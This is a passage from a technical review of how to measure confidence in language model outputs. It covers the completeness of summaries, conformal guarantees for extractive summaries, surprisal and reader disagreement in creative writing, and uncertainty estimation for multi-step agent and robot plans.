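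FineSurE assumes that the list is right and that every key fact matters equally. If the list for the trial summary includes both the side effects and the number of hospitals, omitting either one lowers the score by the same amount. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead weights facts by relevance and importance. It found that models covered the most important facts more reliably than the full set, and generally did better on accuracy than on completeness. Where there is no single source document, *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) defines completeness as the share of relevant facts from a background collection of texts that appear in the answer. This measure assumes that the collection itself is complete.

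VeriScore, from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, avoids the list by counting claims. If Google Search results support S of the claims in an answer, its recall is

recall = min(S / K, 1)

K is the number of correct claims expected in a complete answer. The paper sets it to the median number of claims that the tested models make in answers to prompts of the same kind. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the search results support. VeriScore combines precision (P) and recall (R) using the F1 formula, 2PR / (P + R).

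This is easy to apply to open questions, but it assumes that any K correct claims are as good as any other K. If K is 10, the trial summary's eleven correct claims give it a recall of 1, even though it omits a main finding. K also depends on which models are in the comparison. If they all write shorter answers, K falls, and an unchanged answer can get a higher recall.

A third approach is to state in the question which points the answer should cover. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote about 4,000 prompts such as "Introduce the movie *The Godfather*", each followed by points to cover, including the director, release date and running time. They call these points "key aspects", meaning topics rather than qualities such as correctness or creativity. Each point has a reference answer from Wikidata, a public database.

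UNCLE allows fair comparisons between models because they all have to cover the same points. It assumes that the properties Wikidata records most often for films, companies or diseases are what a reader needs. It also marks each point as correct, incorrect or uncertain, with no separate category for points the answer omits.

### Guaranteeing that important sentences stay in

Measuring completeness with these definitions requires a list or a value for K, but a confidence score has to predict completeness for a new document. One option is to calibrate a judge's completeness scores, though calibrated predictions of FineSurE grades are unreliable for a single summary. Another is to build the summary in a way that makes serious omissions rare.

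Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, do this for extractive summaries, those made of sentences copied from the source. The user chooses β, the share of important sentences that a summary must keep, and α, the acceptable share of summaries that fall short. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, at least 90% of summaries should keep at least 80% of the important sentences. The method works as follows for a set of 99 documents with the important sentences marked.

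1. A language model scores every source sentence for importance, from 0 to 1.
2. For each of the 99 documents, find the highest threshold that still keeps at least 80% of the important sentences.
3. Sort these 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where n is the number of documents and the brackets mean rounding down. Here, that is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the method uses the tenth-lowest threshold.
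4. In each new document, keep every sentence that scores at or above this threshold.

Suppose one of the 99 documents has five important sentences, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The summary has to keep four of them, so the document's threshold is 0.6. If β were 1, the one badly scored sentence would lower the threshold to 0.2. If the tenth-lowest threshold among the 99 documents is 0.35, the summary of a new document keeps every sentence that scores 0.35 or more.

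To see why this works, imagine marking the important sentences in the new document and finding its own threshold. If the document is of the same kind as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. Only in the ten lowest positions is it below the tenth-lowest threshold, which would mean that the summary loses too many important sentences. The chance of success is therefore 90%. The paper's theorem gives the general range:

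1 − α ≤ P(summary keeps at least a share β) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

In this example, the range is from 0.90 to just under 0.91. The result holds even if the importance scores are uncalibrated or inaccurate, but poor scores will lead to a low threshold and a long summary.

Rounding can make β stricter than it looks. If β is 80%, a document with four important sentences has to keep all of them, because three would be only 75%. The news articles in the study had about three important sentences on average, so for many of them the 80% target was in effect 100%.

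Kuwahara and colleagues tested the guarantee on earnings calls by repeating the calibration on 400 random splits of the data. Average coverage, the share of summaries that met the target for β, stayed within the theoretical range apart from minor deviations. The table shows how much text the method removed at β = 0.8 and α = 0.2 with importance scores from two models.

| Source text | Sentences marked important | Removed, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Removed, GPT-4o mini |
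|---|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 10% | 37% | 24% |
| Customer-service conversations | 27% | 49% | 25% |
| News articles | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| Scientific papers, main parts | 6% | 41% | 40% |
| Scientific papers, full text | 1% | 47% | 26% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 81% | 14% | 16% |

The guarantee holds, but the summaries are long. An average earnings call has 46 sentences, about five of them important, and the summary produced using the better model's scores has about 29.

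As a baseline, Kuwahara and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to label each sentence as important or not, and kept the ones labeled important. For the same recall, this produced shorter summaries than the conformal method, but the user can't choose the recall and has no guarantee about it. With the conformal method, a user who wants a shorter summary can lower β or raise α.

### Shorter selections from better scores

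The guarantee holds for any score, so the way to get shorter summaries is to rank the sentences better. To do this, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles*, show a language model labelled examples instead of describing what is important. They choose the examples in four ways and average the four resulting scores for each sentence.

Averaging helps because a document's threshold depends on its lowest-scoring important sentences. Suppose β is 1 and a document has two important sentences. One scorer gives them 0.9 and 0.2, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.8. The threshold would be 0.2 with the first scorer and 0.3 with the second. Averaging the scores gives 0.6 and 0.5, so the threshold rises to 0.5 and the summary can leave out more unimportant sentences. The benefit disappears if both scorers give the same important sentence a low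 score.

Huang and colleagues tested one fixed set-up on seven datasets. Only two involve summaries; the others involve tasks such as finding clauses in contracts, evidence in medical studies and personal information in clinical notes. Average coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target on all seven. At 80% coverage, the combined score removed more text on every dataset than a detailed hand-written prompt did, for almost every value of β. In the best case, it cut the length of the retained text by about half.

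The combined score improved mean average precision, which is 1 when every important sentence ranks above every unimportant one, from 0.35 to 0.52 on earnings calls and from 0.29 to 0.46 on summaries written to answer a particular request. It also beat the hand-written prompts on all seven datasets when GPT-5.6 did the scoring. The method needs four model calls per document instead of one, and 150 to 440 labelled examples per task, 100 of them for calibration.

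### The limits of the guarantee

The 90% in the worked example is an average over similar documents. If 80% of a company's documents are short and 20% are long, the method could succeed on 95% of the short ones and only 70% of the long ones and still average 90%. Huang and colleagues note that separate guarantees for different document lengths or groups of people require a different form of calibration. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration documents. With any one set of 99, the true success rate will typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points. The guarantee no longer applies if the new documents are of another kind or the reader's idea of importance has changed.

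It also covers only the selection of sentences, whereas most people ask language models for summaries in new words. Kuwahara and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to write summaries of earnings calls that kept at least a given share of the important information. Only 55% to 70% of the summaries did so, although the target was 80%. When the conformal method selected sentences first and GPT-4o mini then rewrote them, the summaries were about as short and kept the required share much more often, though less often than the selected sentences did before rewriting. GPT-4o mini also judged whether the rewritten text had kept the information, so its mistakes could affect these figures.

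*CARE* (2026) extends the conformal approach to freely written medical summaries by flagging possible omissions for review. It scores each source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to have omitted it, then calibrates a threshold for each score. A reviewer sees only sentences that pass both thresholds. The calibration is designed to keep the risk of missed omissions below a chosen level with 95% probability, which is stronger than a guarantee about the average. It still depends on sentences being labeled for importance.

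Those labels are often disputed. As Kuwahara and colleagues note, a doctor and a hospital administrator may want different details from the same patient notes. Each could calibrate a threshold on their own labels, but neither guarantee would hold for the other person. Four of the six dataset versions in the study had no sentence-level labels, so Kuwahara and colleagues generated them automatically, either by comparing sentences with an existing summary or by asking GPT-4o mini. For these texts, the guarantee applies to the automatic labels, which may differ from what a reader considers important.

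Even people in the same profession disagree about which omissions matter. OmitEHR learns what belongs in a summary from ones that clinicians wrote in the past. It ranks the sentences in a patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to include their content, and a language model checks which of the top 100 are missing from a new summary. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of the omissions it found in 25 summaries. At least one of them considered 141 meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. When the importance scores came from GPT-5 mini instead, at least one clinician considered 83 omissions meaningful, and both agreed on 17.

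Learning from past summaries therefore helped the system find more omissions that clinicians cared about, but it may still have missed many. The top 100 sentences included only about 52% of those labelled relevant, although some of the other relevant sentences may repeat the same facts. To measure how many omissions the system missed, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient, which was not feasible for Lin and colleagues.

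### When correctness and completeness conflict

Deleting a doubtful claim can remove an error, but it can also create an omission, as it did when Bouchard and colleagues filtered biographies.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to make this choice before writing the answer. The model first reasons about the question, marking each step as reliable or unreliable, and then writes an answer based on the reliable steps. The table shows average VeriScore precision and recall over five sets of factual prompts, before and after this training.

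| Model | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1 | 64.1 | 75.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2 | 70.8 | 79.4 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7 | 72.5 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 70.4 | 67.7 | 79.0 |

Precision rose by 7 to 11 points for every model. Recall fell for all three Qwen models, as expected, but rose for both Llama models. This rise in recall probably comes from the extra training, not from leaving out unreliable material. Two other training methods, which reward factual answers without marking the reasoning steps, raised the recall of Llama 3.1 8B further, to about 81. A second round of training, in which a larger model guided a smaller one, recovered some of the lost recall. For Qwen3 8B, recall rose from 73.1 to 76.8, while precision fell from 70.8 to 69.7.

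The Qwen models' answers also became 56% to 63% shorter, a much larger change than the fall in recall. Much of the deleted text may have been wrong or redundant. But VeriScore would also miss some real losses. Its recall depends only on the number of correct claims, up to K, so an answer could lose its main finding and still have a recall of 1.

During training, Luo and colleagues marked a step as reliable if search results supported at least a given share of its claims. They tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6, and the combined VeriScore was best at around 0.4 to 0.5. Lower thresholds let in more errors, and higher ones removed too much useful information.

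Their justification for a threshold follows the same logic as CURE's reward. If a correct statement gains g points and a wrong one loses l points, the break-even chance of being right is

l / (g + l)

They use the same gain and loss for every step, but the formula could also account for importance. Suppose an error loses 3 points. A minor detail that gains 1 point if correct is worth including only if it is at least 75% likely to be right, while a main finding that gains 5 points is worth including at 37.5%. If the model is 55% sure of both the number of hospitals in the drug trial and the higher rate of side effects in older patients, it should include only the second.

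A 55% chance of being right is still too low for a plain statement about side effects. The model could instead mention the finding and say that it is unsure, so that the reader knows what to check. UNCLE tested whether ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would do this when told to express uncertainty about any point they were unsure of. Yang and colleagues counted a point as unknown to a model if the model never answered a direct question about it correctly in five attempts. In long answers, the models expressed uncertainty about only 0.8% to 6% of these unknown points. These models are now old. Better prompts and further training both improved the results, and training generally helped more.

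## What does uncertainty mean for creative writing?

A reader can check a summary for errors and omissions against its source, but a short story has no source. Its readers may also want to be surprised, so they may welcome an improbable sentence.

| Quantity | What it describes | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | One text under one model | Average negative log-probability per token |
| Variety | All the continuations a model might write | Entropy, or how much sampled texts differ |
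| Chance of being judged creative | One text and a group of readers | Share of readers who call it creative |

The probability that a text will be judged creative is a measure of confidence in a quality, while surprisal and variety are not. They may help predict that judgment, but they can also mislead. A string of random letters has very high surprisal, and a model that picks evenly among fifty clichés has high variety.

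### How predictable are human and model stories?

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared human sentences with sentences that 28 open models wrote at the same points in the stories. The human text came from short stories in *The New Yorker* and from Tell-Me-A-Story, a collection that skilled writers produced in workshops. The procedure had three steps.

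1. Give the model a story up to a certain sentence.
2. Have it write a continuation with exactly as many tokens as the author's next sentence, sampling from its full distribution.
3. Have the same model compute the probability of every token in both continuations.

Besides surprisal, Sui measured how strongly each continuation depends on the story so far, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

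PMI = (1/n) · Σᵢ [log p(tᵢ | story, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) − log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

Suppose the story is about a lighthouse. The word "lamp" might have a probability of 0.2 with the story in the prompt and 0.01 without it, which adds ln 20 = 3.0 to the sum. "Accordion" might have a probability of 0.001 either way, so it adds nothing, although it is far more surprising.

The authors' sentences had 2.0 to 3.9 times the surprisal of the models' sentences, depending on the model and the collection. The PMI of the authors' sentences was 1.4 to 2.6 nats per token lower.

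Much of this gap comes from having each model score its own writing. Suppose a character can leave by the door or the window. A model writes "door" 80% of the time, while human authors write "window" 80% of the time. The model and the authors are equally predictable, with an entropy of 0.50 nats each. The model's surprisal is 0.22 nats for "door" and 1.61 for "window", so the average is 0.50 for its own text and 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 1.61 = 1.33 for the authors' text. The authors' average is 2.7 times as high only because they usually choose the other exit.

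To check for this, Sui had Llama 3.1 8B score the authors' sentences and those of four other models. The table shows the results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Model | Surprisal ratio, self-scored | Surprisal ratio, independent | PMI gap, self-scored | PMI gap, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.28 | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.42 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.30 | 1.02 | −2.20 | −0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.90 | 1.14 | −1.95 | −0.51 |
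| Gemma 3 12B | 3.29 | 1.14 | −1.87 | −0.62 |

With an independent scorer, the authors' sentences are only slightly more surprising than the models'. The PMI gap also shrinks a lot, probably because a model chooses its words based on the story so far, which raises the PMI of its own text. But the gap remains for all four models, so there is better support for the finding that the models' sentences follow more predictably from the story.

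Post-training usually widened the self-scored gap, as these surprisal ratios for the *New Yorker* stories show.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | 3.32 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | – |

A model's average surprisal on its own samples estimates its entropy, so part of the increase comes from post-training narrowing what the model writes. The figures for Gemma 3 4B imply that surprisal fell from roughly 1.1 to 0.75 nats per token on its own sentences and rose from about 2.5 to 2.9 on the authors' sentences. The independent scorer tested only instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't check the comparison with base models.

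The surprisal gap also appears outside fiction. Across eight instruction-tuned models, the self-scored ratio was 3.1 for Reddit stories, 3.1 for student essays and 3.3 for news. The PMI gap was larger for the stories, at −2.15, than for essays and news, at about −1.7.

### Surprise and quality

Sui also tested whether more surprising text is better, using a reward model that predicts which passages expert writers would prefer. The rank correlation between surprisal and predicted quality averaged 0.07 for human-written continuations and 0.11 for model-written ones. For PMI, the averages were −0.11 and −0.08. The signs of the correlations were fairly consistent across models, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ranks. Sui calls the link strong in the paper's conclusion but, more fairly, modest in an appendix.

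In about a third of the combinations of model and dataset, predicted quality peaked at a high level of surprisal and then fell. Allowing for this curve explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation. No human readers graded the passages. Each passage also included the story so far, so a single new sentence may have had little effect on its grade.

In fiction, quality rose slightly with surprisal, the opposite of what we would expect if low probability were a sign of failure. A system that samples ten endings and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability will tend to keep the most predictable one. A consistency-based score has a similar bias, because it gives the lowest score to an ending unlike all the others.

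Improbable writing isn't necessarily good. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers rate expressions in passages by people and language models. An expression counted as creative if it made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed original. The researchers measured how novel the wording was by how poorly it could be predicted from a huge collection of training text.

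The odds that an expression was rated creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the novelty of its wording. Yet about 91% of the ratings in the most novel quarter did not judge the expression creative, partly because creative expressions were rare overall. About a quarter of the creative expressions had less novel wording than average. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses fairly ordinary word sequences. GPT-5's "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel but didn't fit its context. In text by two open models, more novel wording was generally less likely to fit, but Saakyan and colleagues did not find this pattern in the human text.

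Token-level surprisal can also miss surprises in the plot, since a writer can reveal the murderer in plain words. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) looks at events instead and measures tension through forecasts of a story's ending.

### Novelty compared with other outputs

A text can also be novel compared with a set of other texts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models and sampled 50 responses to each prompt from each model. For 79% of the model-prompt pairs, the responses had an average embedding similarity above 0.8.

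In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that responses to the same prompt share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity score above 0.8. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded that score two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all the repetition. Neither study collected human responses for comparison.

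Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and the next most common image, a sculptor, in 18.4%. Counting ideas shows that the river is by far the most common, which token probabilities don't show because any exact sentence about it may be very improbable. The count depends on which responses are in the set, and a rare idea can still be bad. For whole stories, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tests several automatic measures of similarity against human judgements, including one that compares themes, actions and outcomes.

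### Forecasting what readers will say

A confidence score for creativity has to predict readers' verdicts. Suppose six of ten readers call a story creative and four don't. If the ten are typical, the best forecast for the next reader is 0.6. The expected Brier score of a forecast s is

0.6 · (1 − s)² + 0.4 · s²

The expected squared error is lowest for a forecast of s = 0.6, at 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a forecast of 1. The 0.24 comes from disagreement among readers, so studying the text more closely can't reduce it.

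Testing the forecast against the majority verdict would penalise the right answer. The majority says yes, so a forecast of 0.6 looks underconfident by 0.4. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed this using pairs of sentences whose logical relation 100 people had labelled. Forecasts that exactly matched the human split had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25 against the majority label, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary classifier.

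They propose measuring the distance between the forecast f and the human split π for each item:

distance = ½ · Σ |f(c) − π(c)|, summed over possible verdicts c

A forecast of 0.8 for the story above is 0.2 away from the readers' split. Rescaling the classifier's probabilities cut its expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but their average distance from the human split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

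One reader per story is enough to test calibration, but not to find out where the uncertainty comes from. If a model gives each of 100 stories a 0.6 chance of being liked by a reader, its forecasts are calibrated if 60% of readers like each story. They are also calibrated if all readers like 60 of the stories and dislike the other 40, though a better forecaster could then tell the two groups apart. Several readers per story are enough to distinguish these cases. Estimating the share of readers who like a particular story takes many more. With ten readers, the 95% margin of error is about 30 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 points takes more than 90 readers.

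Some disagreement is predictable if the forecaster knows who is reading. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modelled the preferences of 101 readers using 1,471 stories from five datasets. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and the story's emotional course. Lay readers and experts mostly rated different datasets, so the texts or the rating scales may explain some of the contrast.

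Suppose 60% of a story's readers are lay readers and 40% are experts, and that 80% of the lay readers and 30% of the experts like it. A single forecast for all readers would be 0.6, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Forecasting each group separately lowers the expected score to 0.18. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) fits parameters for each human judge, so that it can predict individual answers.

### Do LLM judges capture disagreement?

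An LLM judge can look much more certain than readers are as a group. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one by a reasoning model and one by a model without reasoning training. Their agreement was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All seven preferred the same story overall in only three pairs; coin flips would produce about one.

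The reasoning models' stories received 55% of the readers' overall votes, but an ensemble of LLM judges rated them higher in 59 of the 60 pairs. All five judge configurations favoured the reasoning models, so checking whether the judges agreed with each other would not have revealed this discrepancy. The ensemble had been selected using older stories, on which its ratings correlated at 0.65 with human ratings. Those stories differed more in quality, and readers agreed about them much more, with an alpha of about 0.72. Readers may therefore agree on which stories are clearly bad but disagree about which of two competent stories is better.

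Raters with similar tastes can still show low agreement if one is stricter than another. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), three people rated 100 stories on five qualities, including originality. Their marks differed substantially, yet automatic scores correlated positively with their average marks for all five qualities. The three may have agreed more about the order of the stories than about the marks.

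The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that LLM ratings agree well with human ratings when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately to weakly on individual stories, which are what a confidence score has to assess. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts and found that LLM judges' scores matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed about a response.

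The spread of an untrained LLM judge's scores is also a poor predictor of how much human raters disagree. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), it correlated weakly with the spread of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and not at all for complexity and verbosity.

Training brings a model judge's ratings considerably closer to the distribution of human ratings. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to reproduce that whole distribution and measured the mismatch with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when a judge gives almost no probability to a rating that people often choose. On news summaries, the mismatch for Qwen 2.5 7B was 4.94 without training, 0.74 after training on the most common rating, and 0.52 after training on the distribution. The tests also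 covered chatbot answers and logical relations between sentences, but not fiction.

### Should calibration extend to taste?

Zhang and colleagues limited LoVeC to factuality partly because facts are easier to judge objectively. This is a good reason to start with facts, but it doesn't rule out calibration for taste. A survey can check the forecast "60% of this magazine's subscribers will call this story creative", even though there may be no objective answer to whether the story is creative. No published study seems to have tested calibrated forecasts of this kind for stories.

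The practical objections are stronger. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) avoided asking people to compare stories from different systems because they would have disagreed so much that collecting enough labels would have been prohibitively expensive. Labels can also go out of date, since an image that seems fresh now may bore readers after they have seen it in many other stories. And a forecast of how one magazine's subscribers will respond to a story may be wrong for another's.

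Optimising for the forecast could also favour bland writing. Suppose every reader gives story A three stars out of five, while half give story B five stars and half give it one. A system that maximises the share of readers giving at least three stars will choose A, and one that maximises the share giving five will choose B. An editor needs a forecast of the full distribution of ratings to make that choice, because both stories average three stars.

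## How can confidence in a plan be assessed?

One wrong step can ruin a whole plan because later steps rely on earlier ones, whereas a biography with one wrong date is still mostly right. Many different plans can also reach the same goal, so disagreement between sampled plans doesn't show that any of them is bad. Success also depends on events outside the text, so a sensible plan to book a room fails if somebody else books it first.

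Much of the recent research concerns agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a database or a code editor.

### How risk builds up over many steps

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each has a 97% chance of succeeding at the first attempt. If failures are independent and any failed step makes the whole plan fail, the plan succeeds with probability 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54, but other assumptions give very different results.

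| How failures occur | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent, and any failure is fatal | 0.54 |
| Independent, and the agent repairs half of them | 0.74 |
| Independent, and the agent repairs 80% of them | 0.89 |
| 2% of runs fail at every step for one shared reason, and other failures are independent | 0.80 |
| All failures share one cause | 0.97 |
| No run has more than one failure | 0.40 |

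If the agent fails at 3% of steps but repairs half of those failures, 1.5% of steps fail for good. If failures are independent, a 20-step plan then has a 74% chance of finishing without a permanent failure (0.985²⁰ ≈ 0.74). As with errors in a report, failures that share a cause, such as a misread request, tend to occur in the same runs, so more runs have no failures at the same overall failure rate.

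Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show with a coin toss that perfectly calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated plan. If two steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails, a confidence of 0.5 is right for each step. The product is 0.25, but the plan succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the product is still 0.25 and the plan never succeeds. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

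P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Overconfidence, by contrast, makes the product too high. If an agent states 99% confidence in steps that succeed 97% of the time, the product over 20 steps is 0.82 instead of 0.54. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product over a chain. In the one set-up where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence distorted the product about ten times as much as the correlation did.

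How errors compound over successive steps was also measured in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has 50 steps to complete a chore. A step counted as correct if it didn't take the agent further from the goal, according to the benchmark's planner. For Qwen3.5 9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 0.490, but the observed chance that all 20 were correct was 0.622. Part of this gap probably arises because some chores are harder than others. The correlation between a step being correct and all earlier steps being correct was 0.079 across all chores, but only 0.035 among repeated attempts at the same chore.

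Qwen often failed even after repairing a mistake. Of the runs in which it took a wrong step, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length in about 60%, but only 10% succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used up in undoing the mistake, though harder chores may also cause both more mistakes and more failures. Their figures imply that about a fifth of the runs without a wrong step also failed, presumably because a step that achieves nothing still counts as correct.

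### Qualities of a plan to check separately

A plan can have correct steps and still miss its goal, so whether the steps are correct and whether the plan meets its goal need separate checks. Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a two-day workshop in Leeds for 30 people, costing less than £6,000.

| Quality | Possible fault | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Each step can be carried out | The venue doesn't accept online bookings | Query the booking system or try the step in a simulator |
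| The order is valid | Invitations go out before the venue confirms the date | A program compares what each step needs with what earlier steps provide |
| Constraints hold | The total cost is £6,400 | A program adds up the costs |
| The goal is reached | The group has a room only on the first day | Simulate the plan and test the final state |
| Nothing needed is missing | No step arranges wheelchair access | Compare the plan with a list of requirements |
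| The request was understood | The user meant the village of Leeds in Kent | Ask the user |

A program can test the first four qualities if it has an accurate description of the world. Computer code suits this approach because, as Lin and colleagues note, running tests can settle part of what a confidence score would otherwise have to estimate. A program can also compare a plan with a list of requirements, but somebody has to write the list, and a simulation cannot determine which Leeds the user meant.

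A plan that passes a test in a simulator can still fail, because the simulator may have last week's prices or the venue may cancel. As with a summary, an analyst can turn test results into a confidence score by counting how often plans with similar results succeed in practice.

Separate scores also help a model choose what to do next, because a single score of 0.6 doesn't show what the problem is. If the request is unclear, the model should ask the user a question. If a fact is missing, it should search for it, and if a tool is unreliable, it should query the tool again or use another source.

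### Confidence before the first step

An estimate made before execution can prevent a bad action altogether. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, an early method for deciding when a robot should consult a person. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Ranking possible actions by the probability of their full text would introduce a length bias, so KnowNo uses a multiple-choice question:

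1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The method adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks an answer, and the probability of each letter becomes the score of that option.
3. A conformal method sets a threshold, and the robot keeps every option that reaches it.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

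With 99 labelled scenarios and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score among the correct options. Suppose this is 0.15. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl scores 0.92 and nothing else reaches 0.15, the robot goes ahead.

For a task with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest score that a correct option receives at any step. A threshold below that score keeps the correct option at every step, so the 90% guarantee covers the whole task. If twenty steps were instead certified separately at 97% each, the guarantee for the whole task would be only 1 − 20 × 0.03 = 40%.

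Ren and colleagues calibrated their method on 400 scenarios, and it needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. As with the conformal summaries, the guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but only for cases similar to those used for calibration. Poor scores make the robot ask for help more often. The guarantee also assumes that the person always chooses correctly, and it doesn't cover mistakes in carrying out the plan, such as dropping the right bowl.

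Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate three sources of uncertainty separately. Their method, CURE, is unrelated to Liu and Wang's training method for factual answers, which has the same name. A language model reads the request, the scene and the finished plan, and CURE takes the model's internal activations as input. One small network uses these activations to estimate whether the request is ambiguous (a, from 0 to 1) and how likely the plan is to succeed (p).

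The third estimate measures how unfamiliar the task is. It uses two more networks, one with fixed random weights and another that learns to reproduce its output on known tasks. The gap between their outputs, d, tends to be larger for tasks unlike those in training. With the weights used in the experiments, the total uncertainty is

U = 1 − (1 − 0.6a) · p + 30d

When p = 0.9, a clear, familiar request has an uncertainty, U, of 0.10. U rises to 0.64 if the request is fully ambiguous, and to 0.40 if it is clear but d is 0.01. U can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability of failure.

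The table shows how closely several scores tracked success on two sets of simple robot tasks, using Spearman's rank correlation.

| Score | Kitchen | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.328 |
| Highest option probability in KnowNo | 0.336 | 0.302 |
| Asking a model whether the request is ambiguous | 0.433 | – |
| CURE without unfamiliarity | 0.417 | 0.610 |
| CURE | 0.454 | 0.635 |

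In the kitchen, a single yes-or-no question about ambiguity did nearly as well as the full method, so most of the gain came from checking whether the request was clear. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the other scores, because CURE's networks were trained on labelled examples of similar tasks, while stated confidence needs no training and KnowNo is designed to select options, not to rank plans. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that CURE's scores are uncalibrated and that it must be retrained for each new set of tasks.

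### Judging a completed run

Once an agent has finished, there is much more evidence. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether methods designed for single answers can tell successful runs from failed ones. Five models attempted 200 general tool-use tasks and 278 simulated customer-service conversations about shopping, flights or telecoms. For each task, Bouchard and Chauhan scored one run and used three more to measure agreement. The table gives the AUROC of the best score in each family, averaged over the combinations of model and dataset.

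| Family | Average AUROC | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0.628 | 0 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | 0.691 | 0 |
| Agreement between final messages | 0.603 | 3 |
| Agreement between the types of action taken | 0.705 | 3 |
| Agreement between outcomes, according to an LLM judge | 0.686 | 3 |

Picking the best score from each family after seeing the results favours families with more scores. Four scores were for types of action and only one was based on the LLM judge, so the small difference between the two families means little.

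The usefulness of token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across steps. For Qwen3.5 9B on telecoms tasks, one score had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over the run, but another way of combining the same values gave 0.228. Of the 240 token-based AUROCs, 91 were below 0.5. A developer would therefore need labelled runs from the same model and type of task just to find out whether a high value is a good sign.

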